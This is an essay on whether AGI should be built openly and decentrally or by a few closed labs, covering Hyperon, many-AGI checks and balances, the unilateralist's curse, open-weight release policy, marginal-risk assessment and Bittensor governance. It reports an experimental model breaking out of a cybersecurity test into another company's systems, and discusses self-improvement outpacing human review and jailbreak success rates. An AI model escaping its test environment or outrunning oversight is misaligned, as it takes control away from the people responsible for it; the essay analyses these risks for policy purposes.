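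In Part 1, Goertzel presents Hyperon's growth as incremental, but his other recent work makes it sound less smooth. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, he considers the possibility that 20 mechanisms together would produce a jump that no 19 of them could. He expects that every so often, perhaps after adding ten parts, a team will see them suddenly "click together". The team couldn't predict the size of the jump by testing one part at a time.

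He also told Shapira that a human-level AGI could revise its own code and build new hardware, so progress should speed up once one exists. A later part of the interview, on the step from AGI to superintelligence, is headed "FOOM in a Matter of Months" ("foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff).

Goertzel argues that a takeoff is safer if people can read what is changing, whatever its speed. That seems right as long as they can keep up. A team could review 50 changes a day, but at 50,000 a day it would have to trust other programs to review them. His plan has one good precaution. A new component would first run beside the old one without controlling anything, and would gain authority only if it performed well. But he also wants perhaps a hundred groups to do this at once, with their agents constantly swapping what they have learned. The combined system could then change faster than any one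 group could test it.

All of this assumes that Hyperon works, since observability, gradual takeoff, resistance to copying and a growing lead are supposed to be properties of the finished system. Goertzel himself says that the self-improvement cycle still has to be demonstrated. AI agents might write code too unreliably, the mechanisms might fail to help each other, or people might have to step in as often as before. When he wrote this, ASI:Chain was still on a development network. He also admits that protection against copying would be incomplete at first, because the network would need time to build up experience that a thief couldn't take, so an early AGI might spend its first months without full protection.

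The chokepoint raises a more awkward problem. If Hyperon fails and AGI turns out to need giant data centres, the first step of the argument is false, and governments may be able to enforce a pause after all. If Hyperon succeeds, Goertzel writes, "the chokepoint is gone", but Hyperon itself will have removed it. To make this a reason for building Hyperon, he also has to claim that somebody else would soon have removed the chokepoint anyway. He believes something close to this, since he expects new capabilities to reach everyone within months whoever leads. If he is wrong, his project would take away a means of control that people might have wanted to keep.

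### Many AGIs that check each other

The worry about concentrated power doesn't depend on Hyperon. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017), written at the Foresight Institute in California, argues for a world with many AGIs. It presents its proposals as options to discuss, not as finished policy.

Peterson and colleagues start from the idea that civilisation is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment in which problems go into a sealed box through a window and solutions come out. A box of algae and fish can solve very few problems, a box with a person in it can solve more, and a box with a whole industrial civilisation in it can solve vastly more. Yet civilisation has no single goal. Much of it runs on voluntary exchange. When one person sells another a bicycle, the seller prefers the money and the buyer prefers the bicycle, so both are better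 off, and usually nobody else is worse off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, and Peterson and colleagues think civilisation tends, imperfectly, to make such changes.

They want AGIs to join this system as many separate agents that serve different people. Their main concern is a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which one AGI suddenly takes over and the outcome depends on whether its designers gave it the right goal. Peterson and colleagues agree with him that a sudden takeoff is more likely than a slow one, and more dangerous. But they argue that anyone with enough control over the first AGI to choose its goal should use that control to prevent a takeover and spread the technology among many parties.

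The paper argues that a takeover could at best produce a benevolent dictator. Before the technology arrived, its designers would have to work out what humanity really wants, which people have disagreed about for thousands of years. The paper's model is the United States Constitution, whose drafters cared more about avoiding tyranny than about producing an ideal government and accepted slower decisions to achieve this. This is close to Goertzel's "acatastrophe", and the paper cites his earlier work in support.

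The step from controlling one AGI to balancing many is the weakest part of the case. One team can choose its own system's goal, but a balance requires rivals to release comparable systems at about the same time, and in a sudden takeoff the leader may have little reason to wait. Peterson and colleagues describe a similar problem with future nanotechnology weapons, where fear of a rival's first strike could push even a peaceful country to attack. They admit they see no simple answer.

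Their historical evidence is limited as well. They say that civilisation has already survived many superintelligences, meaning corporations and states. But these consist of people, who can refuse orders and can't copy themselves, and AGIs could be very different. Holding AGIs to any rules would also require software that they couldn't break into. A few programs have a mathematical proof of security, which holds however clever the attacker is, provided its assumptions about the hardware are true. But most developers won't use these methods. The paper estimates that a security mechanism has little chance of wide adoption if it costs even 3% more.

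Even a stable balance among AGIs could leave most people with nothing. People benefit from trade only while they have something to offer, and Peterson and colleagues expect AGI to make human skills almost worthless. They therefore suggest giving everyone alive on a chosen day an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space, with most of it held in trust and released gradually. The proposal is strange, but it addresses a real gap in the case for decentralised AGI.

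Goertzel's plan is also in some tension with this one, although both are described as "decentralised". Peterson and colleagues want no single entity to be able to dominate, whereas Goertzel wants "everyone's thing to be more powerful than anyone's thing", which means one network that stays ahead of all the others. If a small group took control of that network, no system of similar strength would be left to oppose it.

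### One Western project or several

In a 2024 note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weakly favour several Western AGI projects over a merged one, because merging would concentrate power. A merged project would have fewer outside experts watching it, would probably work very closely with the US government, and would have less reason to share what it built. Competing companies have to sell good AI at reasonable prices, so the rest of society becomes more capable too, whereas a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself.

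Laws could require a merged project to sell access to its models, or ban it from political lobbying. Forethought responds that a very powerful project might find a way to drop these policies, whereas competing companies would find it harder to escape their need for customers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also argues that a private company is less likely than a state-led project to end up as a de facto world government, because the company's own government can watch it and starts with far more force, a check that would be lost if the two merged.

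The effect on racing is much less clear. Western companies would stop racing each other, but competition has some benefits for safety, since rivals look for faults in each other's systems. A merged project might gain a bigger lead over China, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. Or China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American weights.

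Hadshar and Davidson say they could easily be wrong. They might change their minds if a merged project were the only way to protect model weights, or if regulation couldn't restrain racing between companies. They also put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer one careful project to five hurried ones. Forethought isn't committed to private competition either, and its *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours a project run by several countries, though concentration of power is one of the main reservations.

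These arguments don't justify having thousands of projects. If the newcomers are much weaker, going from five projects to 5,000 adds far less of a check on the leading project than going from one to five. One of Hadshar and Davidson's ideas for limiting a leader's power is to require the leading project to sell rival AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. The rivals could then stay fairly close without anyone releasing the weights to the public.

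## The case for keeping the most capable systems closed

Forethought's idea of selling rivals a weaker model would keep several projects close behind the leader. Nick Bostrom thinks a close race is one of the main dangers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. He meant mainly source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, since nobody could yet download a capable language model.

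He expects sharing to do good in the short run, because copying an algorithm costs almost nothing and more people can use it sooner. He is much less sure about the period just before superintelligence. By then, someone must have solved what he calls the control problem (making an AI do what its designers intend) and the political problem (making sure whoever has it uses it for the common good).

### How sharing tightens a race

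If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be near the frontier at once. Suppose a laboratory finishes a very capable system and needs another six months to build and test the means of controlling it. With a two-year lead, it can wait and still be ahead. If three rivals are a month behind, waiting probably means losing the lead to whichever of them is least careful. A lead also matters when safety measures make a system worse at its job. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower, only a developer with a big lead can use it without falling behind.

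Bostrom grants that openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits of AI, which is the main hope behind decentralised AGI, but he also describes a case where it could do the opposite. Suppose AGI requires five key ideas, and in a given period a large laboratory has a 50% chance of finding each one while a lone researcher has a 10% chance. If each has to find all five, the laboratory's chance of success is about 3% and the researcher's is 0.001%, a ratio of 3,125 to 1. If other people have already published four of the ideas, the ratio drops to 5 to 1. So if computers are plentiful and only one insight is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small, unknown group builds AGI first and takes control. If computing power is scarce, openness helps those who can buy it, such as governments and rich companies.

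Bostrom also doubts Peterson and colleagues' hope that many AIs would keep each other in check. Openness encourages developers to use the same code, and AIs built from the same code might share a flaw. Even if the AIs did balance each other, people might not benefit. He points out that competition among modern humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet.

Overall, he thinks a tighter race would probably increase existential risk, though he calls the analysis tentative. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today could reasonably disagree, because openness might bring the benefits sooner and spread them more widely. He still wants developers to share safety techniques, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and governance.

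Bostrom also considers starting open and closing later, which would keep the early benefits of openness and avoid a race late in development. But a developer who can close at any time hasn't really promised to share anything. Bostrom mentioned OpenAI, then newly announced, as a project with openness in its name, and it now keeps its most capable models closed.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody is racing, letting many groups decide separately is risky because one group's mistake can do widespread harm even if every other group holds back. In 1859, a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, thinking that a few could do little harm. Plenty of other people could have done this and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

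Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to illustrate a general problem. When any member of a group can do something that affects everyone, the person who most overestimates its value decides for all of them. If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

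1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose 50 groups each have a model that would be dangerous to release, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one group does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With five groups it would be about 10%, and with 200 about 98%. A single release makes a dangerous model available to everyone, so the risk can be high even if no group is greedy or especially careless.

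The number of groups matters much less when a release would be good. If 50 groups each had a 50% chance of wrongly holding back a useful model, at least one would almost certainly publish it. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument for closing only the models whose release would do more harm than good, and nobody can use the formula to identify them.

Developers of open models are in roughly the situation that the unilateralist's curse describes. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the decision to release rests solely on each developer's judgment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standards for when to release a model openly. Nobody can recall the weights after release, which makes the curse worse because a mistake does more damage when it can't be reversed.

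The 64% figure depends heavily on the groups' errors being independent, but developers read the same papers, use similar safety tests and hire from each other. If all 50 groups relied on one shared test with a 2% chance of missing the danger, the chance of a release would be 2%, the same as for one group. If they formed five clusters of ten, each relying on its own such test, it would be about 10%. Treating every group as independent can therefore exaggerate the danger of having many developers.

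But correlated judgments can also be wrong together. If 50 developers all rely on a test that has, say, a 30% chance of missing a biological risk, asking all of them gives no more protection than asking one. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), notes that optimism bias can lead even a single decision-maker into a harmful action. Commercial pressure could have a similar effect, but the basic model leaves it out by assuming that everyone acts for the common good.

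A single developer avoids the unilateralist's curse because no other group can overrule its decision to withhold a release. Bostrom and colleagues consider a deliberately silly rule with the same effect, in which only the tallest person may decide. The rule works quite well in their model, but it gives no protection if the tallest person has bad judgment. Suppose the one company in charge has a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous release. If five independent groups, each with the same chance of error, took a majority vote, the chance of approval would fall to about 6%. If all five had to agree, it would fall to about 0.03%, but any one of them could also block a good release.

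The theory of the unilateralist's curse mostly supports joint decisions. Five closed companies that each decide alone are still subject to the curse, though with five chances of a mistake instead of 50. The curse also applies to decisions other than publishing weights, since a closed company can decide alone to train a dangerous system or connect it to the internet.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Many scientific and political advances also came from people who ignored the consensus. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* concludes that people who want to stop something should argue from its specific harms instead of a general suspicion of acting alone. That seems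 right for most software. With a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, opponents of release can point to a specific harm, and a few bad releases could outweigh many good ones.

### What Dario Amodei wants

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a milder position in a post on the company's website on 27 July 2026. He was responding partly to Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open-weight models, and partly to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese ones. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

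He most fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression at home. He says it makes no difference whether such a model has open weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

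He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems. Here he does think open weights may be riskier, because they are hard to monitor and impossible to recall. But he thinks banning American businesses from using them would be useless, since the ban is unlikely to cover terrorists.

He proposes three measures instead:

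- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Amodei says this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

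The controls on chips and distillation mainly concern China's position in the race. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* summarises critics' replies that cutting off chips encourages China to build its own and that distillation is a legitimate technique. Only the testing requirement directly addresses what a released model can do.

Amodei wants testing to determine whether open models are more dangerous, though he expects attackers to have the advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, whereas developing and distributing a defence would take years. He accepts that testing must be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, which threaten it too.

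He doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails. The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* recounts that in 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that its Opus 4 model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Because the model was closed, Anthropic could still offer it as a service with stricter safeguards. The developer of an open model can't rely on this, and another post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, argues that Amodei's favoured defences for closed models offer open ones little or no protection. If failing the tests is to have consequences, some open models that fail will probably have to stay closed. For the most capable models, this could have much the same effect as a ban on open release, even though open models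 as a category would still be allowed.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. Exempting small developers would partly address this concern, but it wouldn't help a rival whose open model was capable enough to need testing. Amodei's claims about biology need evidence from outside Anthropic as well.

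### Why a pause needs few developers

Keeping the number of developers small also makes it easier to slow AI development. To pause it, governments or companies would have to know who was doing it, and every developer near the frontier would have to stop. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since any one participant can spoil the agreement. If each developer has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, a pause has about a 77% chance of holding among five developers and about an 8% chance among 50.

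It also helps if developers are easy to identify. The day after Amodei's post, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Governments can summon such companies, and their staff can put pressure on them. It is much harder to reach thousands of people who have downloaded a model and can keep retraining it or connecting it to new tools after its original developer has stopped.

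How much open weights interfere with a pause depends on what the pause is meant to stop. Someone who has downloaded a model can improve it, but can't train a much larger one without a great deal of computing power. As long as that remains true, a pause on training larger models could require agreement from only a handful of developers, even if open models had millions of users. Published algorithms that made training much cheaper would be a bigger threat to a pause, and Goertzel expects Hyperon to achieve something close to that.

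Closed development isn't enough to make a pause possible, because nobody can ask a secret project to stop if nobody knows it exists. Bostrom thinks that openness about what systems can do would make it easier for a government to see when and where to intervene. Pausing would be easiest if there were few developers and they kept their weights private but were open about their plans and test results.

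### Racing and secrecy inside closed laboratories

The best reply to the case for closed systems is that closed laboratories may race just as hard as open ones. Bostrom's argument for going slowly depends on the leader being well ahead, and keeping models private doesn't guarantee that. Researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, and competitors can find the same methods independently. Five closed companies within a month of each other would have no more room for a six-month delay than 50 open projects.

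Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open-weight models have stayed about six months behind the closed frontier for several years. Six months would be just enough for the extra control work in Bostrom's example, provided that all the leading closed companies stopped together. If they use that time to compete with each other, the lead does very little for safety. The essay, which is neutral about open weights, adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so hobbyists would not be disrupting something that the big companies have under control.

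Secrecy makes this worse because it hides failures. Bostrom himself points out that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability. If a model can't write a working program, its developers soon find out, but a model with a dangerous flaw may behave well for months. Outsiders could notice what the developers missed, but in a closed laboratory they may have no chance to look, and the company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about what its own staff find. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A similar failure that stayed inside OpenAI might never have become public.

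Some critics also doubt that keeping models closed would work. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, that restricting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. He is also uneasy about leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls. These objections are strongest against rules that cover only one country. Amodei's global testing would avoid that weakness if China agreed to it.

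Bostrom's answer to secrecy is partial openness, in which outsiders help with safety work and supervise a project's plans but don't receive everything needed to copy it. This would preserve most of the benefits of keeping dangerous weights private. It wouldn't stop a race by itself, because inspectors who find a problem would also need the power to make the company wait, and its rivals would have to wait too. Companies would also have to let in people who are looking for problems. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to cyber defence researchers, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

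## The case for open release by default, limited by the risk each release adds

Many people who defend open models have no plan to build AGI. They want hospitals, universities and small companies to be able to run good models on their own machines. They think developers should be free to release a model unless there is evidence that releasing it would make things worse. Their argument depends on having a way to tell whether a release makes things worse, not on Hyperon working or on many AGIs keeping each other in check.

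*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing the risk an open release adds, and later writers on AI risk often cite it. Most of the paper's 25 authors are academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

The case for open release starts with what open weights make possible. A scientist simulating how people behave online may need a model that will write abusive posts, which most closed services would filter out. Companies also regularly retire old closed models, and then nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to anyone. People who download a model can also decide for themselves what it may do, while only the company can decide this for a closed model.

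Kapoor and colleagues also expect open models to fail in more varied ways, because users adapt them differently, but Bostrom feared that developers who share code would share its flaws. Both effects seem likely, because people can retrain a downloaded model for many purposes, yet a flaw from the original training could survive in thousands of their copies.

### The six steps

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. A model that only repeats facts about a virus that are already on Wikipedia, for example, adds very little risk, however alarming the facts sound. Kapoor and colleagues estimate marginal risk in six steps, which also work for an agent framework.

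Suppose a developer wants to publish Porter, an imaginary framework that can keep hundreds of email conversations going for weeks. Both sales teams and fraudsters would find it useful.

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is a gang that sends fake invoices to small firms, using an open-weight model on a rented computer. Government hackers would need a separate analysis, since they could write their own framework.
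2. Work out the existing risk. The gang already uses an older free framework, which can handle 200 conversations a month before it starts mixing them up. One conversation in 100 ends in a payment, so the gang commits two frauds a month.
3. List the existing defences. Spam filters catch many of the emails, banks check some payments, and careful firms phone a supplier before paying into a new account. The one-in-100 success rate already allows for these.
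4. Look for evidence of added risk. The developer could give Porter to some testers and the older framework to others, and have them all try to trick firms that had agreed to take part. Suppose testers with Porter manage 500 conversations a month at the same success rate. The gang could then commit five frauds a month, so the marginal risk is three.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Banks might delay first payments to new accounts, and firms could use Porter to check their invoices. If this stopped half the frauds, the gang would be down to 2.5 a month, only 0.5 more than before.
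6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Banks might not bother with the delay, and more gangs might take up invoice fraud because Porter makes it easy. People could also connect Porter to a better model next year, so the test results could go out of date without the developer changing a line of code.

The developer would still have to decide whether what honest users gain justifies an extra fraud every two months for each gang. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

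It also covers only deliberate misuse and intentionally leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over. That is a serious gap for anything close to AGI. The developer could study invoice fraud carefully and still not learn whether Porter would keep running after its owner tried to stop it.

### What the method found in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had left some steps of the risk assessment incomplete. Those six studies hadn't shown how much danger open models added, although this didn't prove that the models were safe.

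Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two cases themselves. One was the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. People could already do this with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, could be retrained on a particular person, and ran on an ordinary laptop. They judged the marginal risk considerable. But they thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, and recommended acting against the retrained versions and the images themselves. So evidence of added risk doesn't always lead to restricting the release of models.

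The other case was finding security flaws in software automatically. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same ones, and no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

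That judgment is now out of date. In April 2026, Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model after warning that it was adept at finding such flaws, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Mythos is closed, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that the best open Chinese models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The marginal risk might still be low if defenders have improved as quickly, but someone would have to repeat the steps to find out.

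### The 2024 government report and the 2026 letter

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published the report in July 2024. The agency recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them, according to the online knowledge base Longterm Wiki.

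By July 2026, American officials were considering restrictions, mainly because of strong Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies responded with the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July. The letter never mentions AGI. It argues that open models spread AI through the economy, increase competition and prevent customers from being locked into one supplier. It accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It asks the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

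The letter also calls for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Nvidia and the other signatories don't say what counts as demonstrated. If someone must already have used a model to do harm, the standard is much weaker than Kapoor and colleagues', which a developer can apply by testing a model before release. Waiting for harm to occur may be reasonable with invoice fraud, but it would be far too late with a pandemic virus.

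*Cui Bono*, a blog post about the commercial interests involved, reports that the letter had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 within two weeks. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, whoever made the models, and Amazon and Microsoft host open models for customers. Palantir was already working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for American government agencies. Start-ups want something cheaper than paying a closed laboratory for every request. OpenClaw, Nous Research, Prime Intellect and EleutherAI also signed.

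OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, were not among the letter's first 25 signatories but signed later. Two days before the letter, Axios had described OpenAI and Anthropic as united against open models. OpenAI's signature is weak evidence that it changed its mind, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing anything.

Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models tested before release. He agrees that open models can increase access, competition and customers' control, but rejects the claims that they necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He too has a commercial interest, so who signed and who didn't is weak evidence about safety.

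If governments are to restrict releases only on evidence, someone has to collect it. In August, the White House told American AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to The Straits Times. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that any good reason to check closed models also applies to open ones. Since criminals may use an open model with its safeguards stripped out, there is reason to test it in that state. The usual objection, that testing safeguards is pointless when users can remove them, doesn't apply to such tests.

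### Regular releases after independent tests

American laboratories want Congress to give them a "safe harbor" from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, suggests granting this only to laboratories that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

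The main aim is to compete with China. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American companies release open models irregularly, so other developers can't plan around them. The memo also argues that American models can be safer. In a 2025 government test with common jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Stronger safeguards matter less if attackers retrain the weights, but they could still protect ordinary users.

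Independent evaluation would be better than letting each developer judge its own model, which leads to the unilateralist's curse. *Beyond the Binary* similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. Under both proposals, a developer would have to pass a test before releasing a model, whereas the July letter puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

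The Manhattan Institute admits that its plan has a narrow target. The models have to be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the companies' trade secrets. The first requirement makes the second harder to meet. A model that beats every existing open model is more capable than anything people could download before, so evaluators would have to check that the improvement doesn't extend to things like writing malware. A release schedule might also pressure them to approve a model because it was due.

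### Small steps and a rising baseline

A release's marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Porter added three frauds a month compared with the older framework. If the gang could manage only 50 conversations by hand, it would commit one fraud every two months without any framework, and Porter would add 4.5 a month to that. Porter looks safer when compared with the older framework, although the gang commits five frauds a month with Porter in either case.

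Repeated releases make this worse. Suppose there are 1,000 successful cyberattacks a year, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the current total. After 20 releases that each add 5%, there would be 1,000 × 1.05^20, or about 2,650, attacks a year. Every release would pass, though a single release that caused the whole increase would fail. If the rule always compared the total with the original 1,000, the second release would fail.

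*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that percentage increases can mislead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. It recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms. That would make it clearer how much risk each release adds, but the risks from successive releases could still add up.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging open-weight releases against earlier ones, which it calls a slippery slope. OpenAI made a similar comparison for its gpt-oss models, releasing them after concluding that they weren't substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to Transformer. The next developer could then use all of these models as its baseline.

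A reader's comment on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* shows how far the individual margins can fall short of the total. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.2^3) = 89.3%

With two developers the risk would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^2), or 86.4%, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points. The same is true of each of the three, so their additions sum to less than nine points, while the total risk is 89%. Each addition is small because the other two developers would probably cause the disaster anyway.

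Even a release that matches an existing model can add risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the policies of at least six AI companies referred to comparisons with competitors' models. If a company weakens its safeguards because a rival's are weak, misuse will stay at the same level only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold. It is especially doubtful for agent frameworks, which people always combine with a model. Porter might add little risk with today's models, and a new model might add little with today's frameworks, but the two together could be much more dangerous.

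### The defenders' reply

Defenders of open release can answer that withholding a model doesn't remove equally capable ones that people have already downloaded. If a gang can already download a model that writes good malware, blocking a second one like it mostly hurts honest users. The risk a release adds is also easier to measure than its absolute risk. Williams and colleagues, despite their criticisms, call the general approach sensible, partly because catastrophes are so rare that nobody can estimate their absolute probability well.

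The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that attackers seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons need laboratories, materials and practical skill as well as text, and that closed models can provide much of the same text as open ones. This is a good reason to spend more on safeguards such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. The argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks, where a program may be all the attacker needs.

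The case for open release is strongest for models no more capable than those already available. It doesn't justify releasing a more capable one, and it gets weaker if people repeat it after every small advance. Comparing a new model with today's can show whether withholding it would achieve anything. Governments also need to compare it with models from a fixed date, such as 2023, to see how much the total danger has grown.

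*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which kind of baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Companies could do this partly by withdrawing old closed models, but old open-weight models would still be available, so people would have to strengthen their defences or stop before the next release.

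## Who controls the open projects in practice

The case for decentralised AGI holds only if no company, state or founder can take over the system. A public licence doesn't guarantee this, because whoever pays the developers or approves their changes may still decide what is released to everyone else.

Control over an open project can sit in at least five places:

- **Computing power.** Someone supplies the machines that train and run the system, and can withdraw them.
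- **Weights and code.** Someone decides what to publish, when, and under which licence.
- **Money or tokens.** Someone pays for the work. In a token network, large holders can also steer the payments.
- **The hosting platform.** People find and download the project on a website, and the site's owner can remove it or make it hard to find.
- **The right to merge changes.** Anyone can propose a change to open-source software, but only its maintainers can merge it, meaning add it to the official version. On a blockchain, the equivalent is the power to approve upgrades.

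A closed laboratory such as OpenAI holds most of these itself, though it may rent computers. An open project can therefore be less centralised than OpenAI even if one person dominates part of it. But "open" usually describes only the weights and code, and the disputes of the past two years have mostly been about the other four.

### Bittensor and its co-founder

Token holders have most of the everyday power in Bittensor, even though the network's code is public and its miners supply their own machines. Validators score the miners' work, and each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have committed to it.

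Bittensor cuts every validator's score for a miner to the highest level that at least half the stake supports. Suppose one validator has 60% of the stake and two others have 20% each. If the large one gives a miner 0.1 and the smaller ones give it 0.5, all three scores count as 0.1. This stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating the scores of miners they favor, but it also means two of the three validators can rate a miner's work highly without raising its pay.

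Tokens also influence how much money reaches each subnet. Every subnet has its own token, called alpha, and buying or selling it changes the subnet's share of newly issued TAO. In a simplified example, the network issues 100 TAO a day and divides it among three subnets in proportion to their alpha prices of 5, 3 and 2. The first subnet gets 50 TAO. If a large holder sells enough of that subnet's alpha to lower the price to 2, the subnet gets about 29, even though its miners are doing the same work.

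Covenant AI, which ran three subnets and trained Covenant-72B on the Bittensor network, left in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running "decentralization theatre". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare alleged that Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets, removed its ability to moderate its own chat channels, deprecated its infrastructure, and timed token sales to pressure the company. He also said Steeves effectively controlled the "triumvirate", three people who jointly hold the keys for approving network upgrades.

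Steeves replied the next day that he couldn't suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his alpha because the subnets weren't running and were destroying nearly all the tokens meant for miners. By his account, the sales affected the subnets' payments just as anyone's would, and came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily removing Dare's ability to delete posts, which he described as honest criticism, but said he had restored that ability. He wrote that he didn't understand the charge about infrastructure.

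Both men could be partly right about the payments, since a holder can reduce a subnet's income without any special power to suspend it. If Steeves's figure is correct, the direct effect was probably small, but other investors watch what a co-founder sells and may copy him. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's charges.

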